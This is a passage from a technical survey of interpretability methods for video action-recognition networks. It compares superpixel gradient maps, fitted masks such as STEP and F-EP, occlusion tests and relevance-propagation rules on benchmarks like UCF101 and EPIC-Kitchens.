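Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s the distance in position and d_g the difference in gradient. A smaller w gives its term more influence. One version of SWAG-V leaves out the gradient term, another leaves out the colour term, and the combined version uses both, with w_c = 20 and w_g = 9. If the gymnast's sleeve keeps its colour as it moves, one superpixel can follow it from frame to frame, giving the sleeve the same value throughout. This consistency is also partly built into the method, but it follows the content instead of the pixel grid.

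Hartley and colleagues chose the number of superpixels by trying a range of values on R(2+1)D. More superpixels improved the deletion score, which rewards finding small decisive spots, while fewer improved the insertion score, which rewards connected regions. The sum of the deletion score and one minus the insertion score was lowest at 120 superpixels. In a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 pixels, each superpixel then averages about 1,670 pixels, roughly the size of a 12 × 12 block over 12 frames. The best number depends on weighting the two tests equally, which is a choice about the explanation rather than a property of the network.

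A comparison of gradient methods using 100 superpixels raises doubt about their faithfulness to the network. Superpixels weighted by a Sobel filter, which finds edges in the picture without using the network, scored 0.162 for deletion (lower is better) and 0.298 for insertion (higher is better). The plain gradient scored 0.188 and 0.302, so it was worse on deletion and barely better on insertion. Guided backpropagation did best, with 0.113 and 0.371, but it also tends to behave like an edge detector.

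### When averaging cancels evidence

The published SWAG-V formula averages the gradients without taking absolute values. An earlier version for images and video, described by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, adds up absolute values in each superpixel, which they found better than the other ways they tried. (A sum favours large superpixels, and an average does not.)

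Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, derive the signed average as the gradient with respect to a single shift shared by all pixels in a region. If every pixel in a region of n pixels brightens by a small δ, S changes by about nδ times the signed average. The signed average is therefore the right summary for evidence that depends on the region's overall brightness.

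Averaging the gradient over a region fails when the evidence lies in differences within that region. For example, if S = x2 − x1, with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.9, the gradient (−1, +1) averages to zero, yet covering both pixels with a grey of 0.5 lowers S from 0.8 to 0. Averaging over a superpixel that spans two frames can cancel a change detector's gradients in the same way, as can averaging a map over time.

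Absolute values prevent the cancellation, but they also keep the noise:

| Gradients in a region of 1,670 pixels | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half −1 and half +1, from edge or change detectors | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated random values with a standard deviation of 1 | typically within ±0.05 | about 0.8 |

Neither average clearly separates the detectors from the noise. In the two-pixel example, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline of 0.5 before summing would separate them, since (−1) × (0.1 − 0.5) + 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) gives the full 0.8.

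Keeping the sign is also useful in activation maps. *SpeedNet* (2020) describes a network that judges whether a video plays at normal speed or has been sped up. Its maps generally show absolute values, but the map for a video that combines slow motion and normal speed in one picture keeps the signs to separate the two regions.

Gong and colleagues mainly aim to make maps stable across networks. They trained image classifiers on separate halves of the same data, or from different starting weights, and compared the maps. Superpixel maps agreed much better than pixel maps, though part of this agreement is automatic because both maps of a picture share the same superpixel borders. Gong and colleagues also note that differences between networks are less of a problem when someone is debugging a single network. In that case, the averaging may remove what is specific to that network.

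### Scores on C3D and R(2+1)D

Hartley and colleagues measured deletion and insertion on 18,362 clips from Kinetics-400, each the middle 16 frames of a video. For localization, they used 10,704 clips from UCF101 with one annotated person or object. They turned each frame's map into a box and counted a clip as correct if the average overlap (IoU) between box and annotation across the 16 frames exceeded 0.5. The table gives the results for R(2+1)D. The localization error is for boxes drawn from the map's rescaled values.

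| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Localization error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed map of the centre | 0.167 | 0.304 | 87.9% | not reported |
| Fixed map of a random point | 0.265 | 0.322 | 90.5% | not reported |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.287 | 90.7% | not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 0.118 | 0.447 | 85.4% | 0.15 s |
| Saliency Tubes | 0.118 | 0.447 | 85.6% | 0.05 s |
| SWAG, each frame separately | 0.069 | 0.222 | 90.3% | not reported |
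| SWAG-V, colour | 0.113 | 0.372 | 71.8% | 0.68 s |
| SWAG-V, colour and gradient | 0.111 | 0.381 | 70.0% | 0.74 s |
| SWAG-V, gradient | 0.080 | 0.343 | 69.9% | 0.40 s |

SWAG-V locates the action far more often than the activation maps do, though it still misses it in 70% of the clips. Hartley and colleagues attribute the activation maps' poor result to the stretching in time. Another reason may be that superpixels follow object outlines whatever values they carry, which helps any box drawn around them fit the object. A control with the same superpixels and random values would show how much of the gain comes from the outlines alone.

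The comparison with SWAG on separate frames doesn't isolate the benefit of linking frames either. The image version uses 300 superpixels per frame, or up to 4,800 per clip, so its regions are much smaller, as well as limited to single frames. The size difference could explain its better deletion score and lower insertion score.

On C3D, the combined version of SWAG-V scored about the same as Grad-CAM on insertion (0.314 against 0.313) and better on deletion (0.087 against 0.157). The fixed map of the centre also scored better than Grad-CAM on deletion, at 0.153.

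### What each method requires

| | Grad-CAM | Saliency Tubes | SWAG-V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail in space | The late layer's grid, such as 4 × 4 or 7 × 7 | The same grid | About 120 regions per clip, with borders that follow the picture |
| Detail in time | One or two slices in the 3D networks above, more if the network keeps its time steps | The same slices | Borders can move in every frame, but each region keeps one value |
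| Passes | One forward, and one backward as far as the late layer | One forward | One forward and one backward to the pixels, plus clustering |
| Network | Needs a layer whose features keep their places in the picture | Needs one linear layer after the last features | Needs gradients at the pixels, and rectifiers for guided backpropagation |

Hartley and colleagues could not test Saliency Tubes on C3D because the method requires a single linear layer. SWAG-V has a similar restriction on transformers. Because they usually have smoothed rectifiers, its rule for discarding negative gradients would need adapting. Using the plain gradient would avoid that, but on R(2+1)D it did little better than the Sobel filter.

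Activation maps can also serve as a first step, where coarseness matters less. *WSPolypNet* (2026) trains a 3D network to tell whether a colonoscopy clip contains a polyp, using one label per clip. The network's class activation map gives the polyp's rough location, which a separate stage then refines.

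## Fitting a mask to the whole clip

A gradient map shows how S changes when pixels change slightly. Another way to explain a prediction is to look for a small part of the clip that is enough for the network to recognize the action. A mask M holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel of each frame, which sets how much of that pixel the network receives. A program runs the network on the masked clip, computes the gradient with respect to the mask, adjusts the mask slightly toward a small part that is still enough, and repeats these steps several hundred times. It displays the final mask as the map and uses the gradient only to guide the search.

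The masked clip is usually a blend of the clip and a blurred copy B:

M ⊗ X = M · X + (1 − M) · B

A pixel with M = 1 stays sharp, and one with M = 0 takes its value from the blurred copy. By the chain rule, the derivative of S with respect to a mask value is

∂S/∂M = (X − B) · G(M ⊗ X)

summed over the three colour channels. If every mask value is α, the masked clip is B + α(X − B), and the formula gives the quantity that Integrated Gradients averages on its path from the baseline to the clip. Mask fitting takes a different path, but each step still uses a gradient that has passed through the network's gates, pooling and strides. If the final mask is smooth, the smoothness must come from somewhere else.

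### Extremal Perturbation

The simplest objective rewards a high class probability P and charges for every pixel the mask keeps:

maximize P(M ⊗ X) − λ ΣM

The result depends heavily on λ. The mask is empty if λ is too large and keeps everything if it is too small, and Li and colleagues note that the right balance is hard to find. Extremal Perturbation, which Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi introduced for images in 2019, has the user set the mask's size instead, as a share v of the clip, such as 10%. It then searches for the mask of that size with the highest P, repeats this for several sizes, and keeps the smallest mask that reaches a chosen probability.

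In practice, a penalty enforces the area:

maximize P(M ⊗ X) − λ Σ (sort(M) − r_v)²

Here sort(M) lists the mask values from largest to smallest, and r_v is a list of the same length in which the first fraction v of entries are ones and the rest are zeros. For a mask with the values 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 and a v of 40%, the sorted list is (0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), r_v is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.31. The penalty pushes the two largest values towards 1 and the others towards 0, wherever they are in the clip.

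Each update is M ← M + ε∇M, where ∇M is the derivative of the whole objective with respect to the mask and ε is the step size.

The objective uses the probability rather than S, so a mask can improve the objective by hiding evidence for other classes. If a beam at the edge of the picture makes "balance beam" more likely, blurring it raises the probability of "floor gymnastics" even if the score for floor gymnastics stays the same. A fitted mask also shows only one sufficient part of the clip. When several frames contain the same evidence, the mask may keep any of them, so the network may still use a region that is dark in the mask.

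The mask may also create evidence instead of preserving it. Li and colleagues point out that the objective resembles the one used to construct adversarial inputs, which fool a network with patterns that mean nothing to people. Extremal Perturbation guards against this by fitting a coarse mask and enlarging it with a smooth kernel. Li and colleagues' video version uses a 16 × 16 mask for each 112 × 112-pixel frame, so a 16-frame clip needs 4,096 values instead of 200,704. Such a mask can't contain single-pixel speckle, whatever the network responds to.

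### STEP

The coarse mask still has a separate slice for each frame, and nothing links the slices. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* extended Extremal Perturbation to video by giving the whole clip one area budget. The masks then kept large regions in some frames and almost nothing in others. They favoured the first and last frames on R(2+1)D, and the early frames on VGG16-LSTM, an image network followed by an LSTM. These preferences may be partly correct, since Anders and colleagues found that C3D also relied more on the frames at the ends of a clip.

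STEP, short for Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation, adds a penalty that favours regions lasting several frames. It averages the mask over small ellipsoids that extend over height, width and time, then applies the same sorted penalty to these averages:

maximize P(M ⊗ X) − λ₁ Σ (sort(M) − r_v)² − λ₂ Σ (sort(M ∗ K) − r_v′)²

K is the ellipsoid, ∗ is convolution, and v′ is the area share adjusted for the convolution. An average is 1 only if the mask is 1 throughout the ellipsoid. An ellipsoid spanning 11 × 11 pixels and seven frames has 311 positions, 81 of them in the middle frame. A region that fills the ellipsoid only in that frame therefore gets an average of 0.26, while one that fills it in all seven gets 1. A small region that moves quickly also gets a low average, because the ellipsoid does not move with it.

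Li and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that the evidence in a video usually lasts for some time and changes gradually. They considered penalizing differences between frames directly, but expected that this would make the masks too uniform.

The table shows the pointing-game results. "Even budget" gives every frame the same area, and "Gaussian smoothing" averages the mask over three neighbouring frames on each side during fitting.

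| Method | EPIC-Kitchens, R(2+1)D | EPIC-Kitchens, VGG16-LSTM | UCF101-24, R(2+1)D | UCF101-24, VGG16-LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEP | 9.0% | 9.1% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| One budget for the clip | 8.1% | 6.1% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Even budget | 7.9% | 8.7% | 47.4% | 53.2% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 7.7% | 7.1% | 50.3% | 54.3% |

STEP's clearest gain was on UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D. On the same videos with VGG16-LSTM, both simpler methods did slightly better than STEP. The test sets were small, with 120 videos from UCF101-24 and 100 clips from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of first-person cooking videos.

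For the recurrent network, the experimenters blocked gradients from passing through the LSTM's hidden state and averaged the probabilities over all time steps, to keep the gradients from vanishing. The update for frame 3, for example, therefore leaves out that frame's effect on the outputs at later steps. This may be one reason an even budget suits the network.

In a separate timing test, they attached background frames to part of an action clip and checked whether the most important frame fell within the action. On R(2+1)D, it did in 34% of clips without smoothing, 46% with Gaussian smoothing over one or two frames on each side, and 47% with STEP. Gaussian smoothing alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. On VGG16-LSTM, STEP reached 49%, but a backpropagation method designed for recurrent networks reached 57%.

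Fitted masks can also compare networks. R(2+1)D needed an average of 17.0% of a UCF101-24 clip to keep its original probability, while VGG16-LSTM needed 28.0%. The suggested explanation is that the LSTM receives almost empty features from any frame whose visible region is too small.

### Smoothness that comes from the method

STEP masks are smooth by design, so a smooth mask is not evidence that the network attends smoothly. The coarse grid removes fine spatial detail, and the ellipsoids discourage regions that appear for only one frame. When they later compared methods, Li and colleagues also summed the masks for four area budgets, from 5% to 20%, and blurred the sum with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Fitting a mask to a network with random weights would show how much of the smoothness remains when the network has learned nothing.

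The penalty can still help find a good mask. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, with a budget of 15%, the mask fitted with the ellipsoid penalty kept the class probability high and the one fitted without it did not. In principle, the unpenalized search can't have a worse optimum, because it could also have found any smooth mask of that size, so it must have stopped at a poor solution. The smooth mask's success means that a steady region is enough for the network, but not that the network normally relies on one.

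The penalty with eight-frame ellipsoids also raised insertion scores on R(2+1)D, from 0.761 to 0.805 on UCF101-24, from 0.448 to 0.520 on EPIC-Kitchens and from 0.355 to 0.389 on Something-Something v2. Connected regions tend to get higher insertion scores, so part of the gain may come from their shape. On a recurrent network, the scores changed by at most 0.009.

Some masks show a background object rather than a person. On UCF101-24, masks with budgets as small as 5% could keep the network's probability high by showing such an object, for example the backboard in a basketball clip. The shape penalty allows this because it doesn't determine where the region goes.

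### F-EP

Lin and colleagues build smoothness into the updates instead of adding a penalty. Their method, Frequency-based Extremal Perturbation (F-EP), repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the mask gradient ∇M as in Extremal Perturbation.
2. Apply a three-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which expresses ∇M as a sum of cosine waves over height, width and time, with one coefficient per wave.
3. Keep the coefficients in the lowest share r_l of frequencies on all three axes, and optionally those in the highest share r_h on at least one axis. Set the rest to zero.
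4. Transform the result back and use it to update the mask.

FORGrad filters a gradient map once, in space only, whereas F-EP filters every mask update in space and time. Lin and colleagues argue that filtering the gradient is equivalent to filtering the mask because the transform is linear, which is true of a single update. Over many updates, the filter changes the masks at which later gradients are computed, so the result is generally not a filtered copy of the Extremal Perturbation mask. If the starting mask is uniform, F-EP searches only among masks made of the allowed frequencies, apart from changes made to keep values between 0 and 1.

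The shares apply to each axis separately, not to the total number of coefficients. A low share of 0.7 on all three axes keeps 0.7³, or 34%, of the coefficients. A high share of 0.2 keeps 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, because a wave only has to be fast on one axis to be kept. So F-EP's setting for R(2+1)D on UCF101-24, with a low share of 0.5 and a high share of 0.2, keeps far more high-frequency coefficients than low-frequency ones.

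Lin and colleagues varied the low-frequency share on EPIC-Kitchens, using no high frequencies. The table gives their Spatiotemporal Consistency score, which measures overlap with the annotated boxes. A share of 1.0 corresponds to unfiltered Extremal Perturbation.

| Low share on each axis | Coefficients kept | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 55.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 61.9% |
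| 0.4 | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 62.7% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 58.0% |

The peak of 67.8% occurs only at a share of 0.7. Results for the other shares from 0.3 to 0.8 lie between 61.9% and 63.5%, only slightly above STEP's 61.0%. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise up to 0.7 to useful detail and the fall beyond it to excess detail, but the other results change gradually and give no reason to expect a jump of five points. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the peak is a real optimum or due to chance.

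Adding high frequencies did not raise consistency above the peak. With low shares from 0.3 to 0.6, every combination scored between 61.7% and 63.0%, and no combination used a low share of 0.7. At a low share of 0.3, adding high shares up to 0.5 left consistency at about 61.9%, even though the updates then contained about 90% of all coefficients. The high frequencies seem to have had little effect on consistency.

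The result for the smallest share also suggests that a mask can score well on this measure without moving. For a 16-frame clip, a share of 0.1 leaves only the constant component over time, so every update is the same in all frames. If the starting mask is also the same in all frames, the final mask can't move. Yet the score is 55.5%, about twice Grad-CAM's 27.2%.

F-EP's smooth masks sometimes don't match the content of the clip. Many EPIC-Kitchens clips don't show the labeled object in every frame, but F-EP highlights something in each frame anyway. In a clip labeled "cupboard", it follows the cupboard for most of the scene but also marks a closet. Filtering can also lower the class probability. In one example, the Extremal Perturbation mask preserved a probability of 1.0, while the steadier F-EP mask preserved 0.85. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability and faithfulness can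 conflict. On average, though, F-EP was no less faithful than unfiltered Extremal Perturbation on EPIC-Kitchens. The network still recognized the object in 44.4% of clips masked with F-EP, compared with 43.4% for Extremal Perturbation.

### Adaptive occlusion

In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues test the moving covers described earlier one at a time instead of searching for a mask. For a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 pixels, they place 196 covers of 16 × 16 pixels in the first frame, eight pixels apart.

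A person's arm and leg may matter only together, so the method can merge covers that move alike. It compares the covers' frame-to-frame displacements using cosine similarity, which is 1 when one cover's displacements are a fixed positive multiple of the other's. It then groups each cover with those that move most similarly and runs the network with the whole group in place.

If Ω_i is 0 where cover i lies and 1 elsewhere, the final map is

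map = (1/N) Σ Ω_i · f(Ω_i · X)

where f is the class score and N is the number of covers. A pixel is bright if the score falls when something covers it. But as the formula is written, a pixel that no cover reaches is brighter still. Suppose each of the 196 single covers leaves a score of 0.9, except four covers on the gymnast, which leave 0.5. A gymnast pixel under those four covers gets 0.882, a wall pixel under four others gets 0.873, and a pixel that is never covered gets 0.892. This can happen when the camera pans, because all the covers start in the first frame and none of them follows content that enters later.

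The faster version estimates every cover's effect from one gradient, using the linear approximation described at the start, instead of running the network for each cover. It can also fill the covered region with values typical of its surroundings. The ordinary version has to run the network on many random fillings and average the results, but the linear version needs only the mean filling. When a cover's estimated effect is unusually large, the method recomputes the gradient at a covered clip, where the approximation should be better.

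The table gives the results for R3D on UCF101. "Fixed occlusion" uses blocks that last eight frames and don't move. (The Grad-CAM scores differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from another version of the experiment.)

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Time per map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0.203 | 0.656 | 68.8% | 0.02 s |
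| Fixed occlusion | 0.149 | 0.631 | 65.9% | 4.76 s |
| STEP | 0.145 | 0.555 | 70.5% | 18.71 s |
| Adaptive occlusion | 0.155 | 0.671 | 73.3% | 0.73 s |
| Adaptive occlusion with gradients | 0.196 | 0.618 | 71.8% | 0.44 s |

Using gradients cuts the time by 40%, but makes the deletion score almost as poor as Grad-CAM's. Most of the time saved over fixed occlusion comes from using fewer covers, because each one lasts for the whole clip.

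One cover hides about 2% of the clip, but merging six can hide up to 12%. Merging improved the exact version's deletion score from 0.161 to 0.155 but worsened the approximate version's from 0.181 to 0.196. This is consistent with the linear approximation being less accurate for larger covers, since it is meant for small changes.

Uchiyama and colleagues also found STEP's maps noisy and blamed its low insertion score on their lack of coherence in space and time. So the ellipsoid penalty encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it. Uchiyama and colleagues' own maps are averages over tubes 16 pixels wide that follow the flow, which makes them steady along the motion even before the network influences them.

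### Masks over frames

Blurring or covering pixels does not test whether the order of the frames matters. *Interpreting video features* (2020) uses a mask m with one value per frame and two ways of altering the clip. The "freeze" operation replaces a frame with the previous one:

x̂_t = (1 − m_t) · x_t + m_t · x̂_{t−1}

The "reverse" operation plays each run of selected frames backwards. If frames 4 to 8 are selected, the network receives the frames in the order 1, 2, 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 9 and so on.

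The program looks for the mask that most lowers the class score while selecting few frames:

minimize λ₁ Σ|m_t| + λ₂ Σ|m_t − m_{t+1}|^β + S(altered clip)

This is the opposite of STEP's search, which is designed to keep the probability high. The middle term favours unbroken runs of frames, so some of the continuity again comes from the method.

The experiments compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory preserves spatial layout. Playing whole Something-Something videos backwards lowered I3D's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.43 to 0.09, and the recurrent network's from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH, a dataset of simple actions such as walking and boxing, both scores fell by only 0.06. Frame order therefore matters a lot for some tasks. The masks also suggested that I3D relied on shorter events than the recurrent network did.

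When mask values lie between 0 and 1, freezing slows the change between frames but doesn't stop it. If a pixel has values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four frames, freezing the last two completely gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With mask values of 0.5 for those two frames, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.65. A moving object also leaves a faint image at its earlier position.

### Separate masks for appearance and time

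*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) fits two masks jointly. The appearance mask M_a has a value for every pixel of every frame and controls blurring. The frame mask M_m has one value per frame and controls whether the network receives that frame. If a frame's value is 0.5 or less, the program replaces the frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, including its blurred regions. This avoids ghosts because each replacement is a copy of one frame rather than a blend.

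The program copies whole frames, so a small change in M_m usually doesn't change which frame it copies. The true gradient is then zero and can't guide the search. Vasu and colleagues therefore run the network on the copied frame but calculate the update as if they had used a weighted average of the candidates.

On networks that predict a noun and a verb separately, such as "plate" and "put down", the noun is meant to guide the appearance mask and the verb the frame mask. The objective also includes three kinds of penalty:

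- The area penalty applies only when a mask exceeds its budget. In the five-value example, a mask that keeps a single pixel has the sorted values (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Extremal Perturbation charges it 1 for not using the second permitted pixel, but the one-sided penalty charges nothing.
- A smoothness penalty, taken from STEP, averages the appearance mask over ellipsoids.
- The separation penalty is the average of M_a · (1 − M_m) over all pixels. It charges for highlights in frames that the program replaces, since the network never receives those pixels.

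In a test that added the components one by one, the separation penalty had the largest effect. It lowered the deletion score from 0.52 to 0.21 for pixels and from 0.48 to 0.08 for frames.

The next table compares deletion scores on TSM. Lower scores are better. EGTEA Gaze+ is another set of first-person cooking videos. "Pixels" means blurring the highest-ranked pixels first, and "frames" means freezing the highest-ranked frames first. The single mask uses Vasu and colleagues' procedure without separating appearance from time.

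| Method | EGTEA, pixels | EGTEA, frames | EPIC-Kitchens, pixels | EPIC-Kitchens, frames | Something-Something v2, pixels | Something-Something v2, frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.43 | none | 0.18 | none | 0.14 | none |
| Extremal Perturbation with a frame mask | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| STEP | 0.51 | none | 0.23 | none | 0.17 | none |
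| STEP with a frame mask | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Single mask | 0.43 | none | 0.22 | none | 0.18 | none |
| Factored masks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The factored masks have the lowest score in five of the six columns. Extremal Perturbation with a frame mask does better in the sixth, pixels on Something-Something v2. On TimeSformer, the factored masks are best in all six comparisons.

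Part of the advantage for pixels may come from the test. While the program blurs pixels, the frames outside the frame mask stay frozen as copies of kept frames, so a patch blurred in a kept frame is also blurred in its copies. That can make the probability fall faster than in a clip where all the frames are different.

The claim that the masks are about five times sparser also needs context. On EPIC-Kitchens with TSM, the appearance mask kept 10.3% of the pixels and STEP's mask kept 66.1%. But STEP's two-sided area penalty pushes its mask to fill its budget, which was about half the clip here. Li and colleagues ran STEP with budgets of 5% to 20%. The single mask, which has the one-sided penalty, kept 21.1%, so separating appearance from time accounts for at most a factor of two here.

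Li and colleagues reject deletion as unreliable because scattered holes can fool a network, but Vasu and colleagues prefer it to insertion. Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion favours large masks when the mask values are nearly all 0 or 1. They tested this by enlarging artificial masks from 5% to 60% of the clip while keeping the share of well-chosen pixels constant. Insertion scores rose by 16% to 61%, while deletion scores fell by only 9% to 12%. The experiment does not address the problem of scattered holes, so deletion can still be biased too.

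A more direct test is whether the masked clip keeps its original label. On the two cooking datasets, at least 96% of clips did. On Something-Something v2, keeping only the selected frames preserved TSM's prediction in 13% of clips and TimeSformer's in 41%. Freezing the selected frames changed TSM's prediction in 62% of clips. The masks for this dataset seem to include frames that the prediction depends on, but too few for the network to recognize the action.

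Something-Something v2 has no separate noun and verb labels, so Vasu and colleagues added a term that rewards the frame mask for matching the amount of optical flow in each frame. In a trial on 50 clips, the correlation between the mask and the flow was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. A mask that highlights movement on this dataset may therefore reflect the added term more than the network. On the cooking videos, the masks do not fully separate the noun from the verb, because the noun and the verb had similarly strong effects on both masks.

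### Clips unlike the training videos

All these methods run the network on altered clips, so a fall in the score may mean only that the altered clip is unlike the training data. Vasu and colleagues blurred regions instead of blacking them out because blurring preserves the general layout of the scene. But ordinary footage rarely shows one sharp hand in a heavily blurred kitchen, so blurred clips may still be unlike the training data.

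Freezing frames can also make a clip unusual by introducing an abrupt jump. In a clip that TSM labels "pour water", the frame mask keeps frames 3 and 6 of the eight, numbered from 0. Replacing each dropped frame with the nearest kept one gives the network the sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. This compresses three frames of movement into a single step, although Vasu and colleagues describe freezing as removing the motion completely.

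The unfamiliarity of an altered clip matters less when the network's score stays high. For the verb "wash", the frame mask kept an average of 0.8 of eight frames, while the network's confidence in the verb was about 90%. From this average, which comes from five clips, Vasu and colleagues suspect that the network recognizes washing from the sink and running water. They suggest freezing the whole clip on its most informative frame. If the confidence stays high, the network doesn't need the washing motion, however strange the frozen clip is. If it falls, either the missing motion or the strangeness could be responsible.

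## Relevance rules that replace the plain gradient

Fitting a mask to one clip can take several hundred runs of the network, but most of the methods below take about as much computation as one or two gradient calculations. Some keep the single backward pass but change the rule for what each layer sends back. One, READ, needs no backward pass. The rules depend on a network's components, so each type of network has its own. Hardly anyone has tested whether the maps agree from frame to frame.

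### Guided Backpropagation

An ordinary rectifier passes the gradient back only if its input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient itself to be positive. If a is the unit's output and R is the gradient from the layer above, the unit sends back R when a > 0 and R > 0, and zero otherwise.

Guided Backpropagation produces sharp outlines, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it tends to behave like an edge detector. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Nie, Zhang and Patel that supports this warning. It shows that the method partly reconstructs the input picture, and that the reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. This fits the method's poor faithfulness in the surveillance experiment.

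On video, Guided Backpropagation also drops the signal from one of the two frames that many change detectors compare. Suppose S = f2 − f1, where f1 and f2 are the outputs of the same rectifier in two neighbouring frames. The gradient is −1 for f1 and +1 for f2. The rule discards the −1, so frame 1 goes dark even though S depends on both frames. The plain gradient has the same absolute value for both frames at this layer, so here the rule adds flicker.

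### Rectified Gradient

Rectified Gradient, the remedy Kim and colleagues propose for irrelevant features that pass the gates, sets a stricter condition. It multiplies each unit's output by the gradient that reaches it, which estimates how much the unit adds to the score, and sends the gradient back only if

a · R > τ

where τ is a threshold. With τ = 0, the rule is the same as Guided Backpropagation.

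Suppose the score is a1 + 10a2 − 100a3 + 1000a4 and units a1 to a4 output 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold keeps only one unit, that unit is a2. The unit a4 has the largest gradient but contributes nothing, and a3 has the largest effect but lowers the score, so neither is a reason for choosing the class.

The user sets τ as a percentile of the contributions in each layer. Most units in a rectifier network output zero, so most contributions are zero, and percentiles from 20 to 80 gave nearly the same map. Higher percentiles made the map sparser. For a photograph of a butterfly, the map showed the insect with nearby flowers or grass at settings between 80 and 90, and mainly the spots on its wings above 95.

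Rectified Gradient had less total variation and less attribution on the background than the methods it was compared with. In the table, "Remove" is the earlier retraining test on CIFAR-10, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels. "Keep" replaces the lowest-ranked pixels, so a good ranking keeps accuracy high. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Remove | Keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.556 | 0.444 |
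| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLift | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| Rectified Gradient | 0.539 | 0.338 |

The lead is clear only in the second column, and thresholding may have weakened the competing methods' rankings in both tests.

All of these experiments used still images, so they did not test how steady the maps would be on video. A hard threshold could make the maps flicker. If the threshold τ is 0.50 and a unit on the gymnast's arm contributes 0.51 in frame 7 and 0.49 in frame 8, the rule passes its gradient in frame 7 and blocks it in frame 8.

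The method's treatment of padding would also need care on video. Convolutions usually pad the picture with zeros at its edges, which can produce strong false contributions there, so Kim and colleagues set the gradient at the border to zero before it passes back through a padded layer. Doing the same along the time axis would erase the gradient at the first and last time steps, and a layer with only two time steps would lose all of it.

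### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a quantity called relevance, which starts equal to the class score. Each backward step divides a unit's relevance among its inputs, usually in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 4 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to its output, they receive 3 and 1.

As Hiley and colleagues explain in their survey, a method counts as LRP if the relevance in every layer adds up to the network's output and each unit's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives. A meaningless map can satisfy these conditions. For example, a rule that sent all the relevance to the top left pixel would preserve the total.

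Preserving total relevance doesn't remove grain either. In a rectifier network, epsilon-LRP, a common version of LRP, gives the same map as the gradient times the input, so its maps contain the same speckle. Kim and colleagues left it out of their numerical tests because of this equivalence. Other versions divide relevance differently. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Anders and colleagues applied to C3D, defines a unit's relevance by comparison with a chosen reference point.

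The survey also reports the Integrated Gradients paper's objection that LRP lacks implementation invariance, meaning it can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

### Separating motion from appearance

LRP works on 3D networks without changes because its rules apply to any number of dimensions, but its maps don't separate appearance from motion. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* separates them by comparing relevance with and without motion in the input, which gives each frame one map for appearance and one for motion. The paper calls this representation naive and demonstrates it on two clips from UCF101. In their survey, Hiley and colleagues interpret the results as showing that some objects are relevant much more for their motion than for their appearance.

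Subtracting relevance maps can assign motion relevance to regions that never moved, because each map's total is fixed by the score S. Suppose repeating one frame to remove the motion lowers S from 8 to 4. The total relevance then halves too. If every region's relevance halves, a still wall's relevance falls from 2 to 1, and subtraction gives the wall a motion relevance of 1. Dividing each map by its total before subtracting would avoid this, but it would also hide how much the motion added to the score.

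*Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) continues this work with a method called selective relevance and finds that 3D networks are biased towards spatial context. Separating the two kinds of relevance makes a map easier to interpret but no steadier. Pooling and striding cause flicker, so a method that treats changes in relevance over time as evidence of motion also needs a way to exclude that flicker.

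### Excitation Backprop for recurrent networks

The networks so far pass information forward through layers. A recurrent network also passes it from one time step to the next. Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, developed a backward rule for an image network followed by an LSTM. The rule sends probabilities back instead of gradients. A unit j divides its probability among its inputs in proportion to

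(output of input i) × (weight from i to j)

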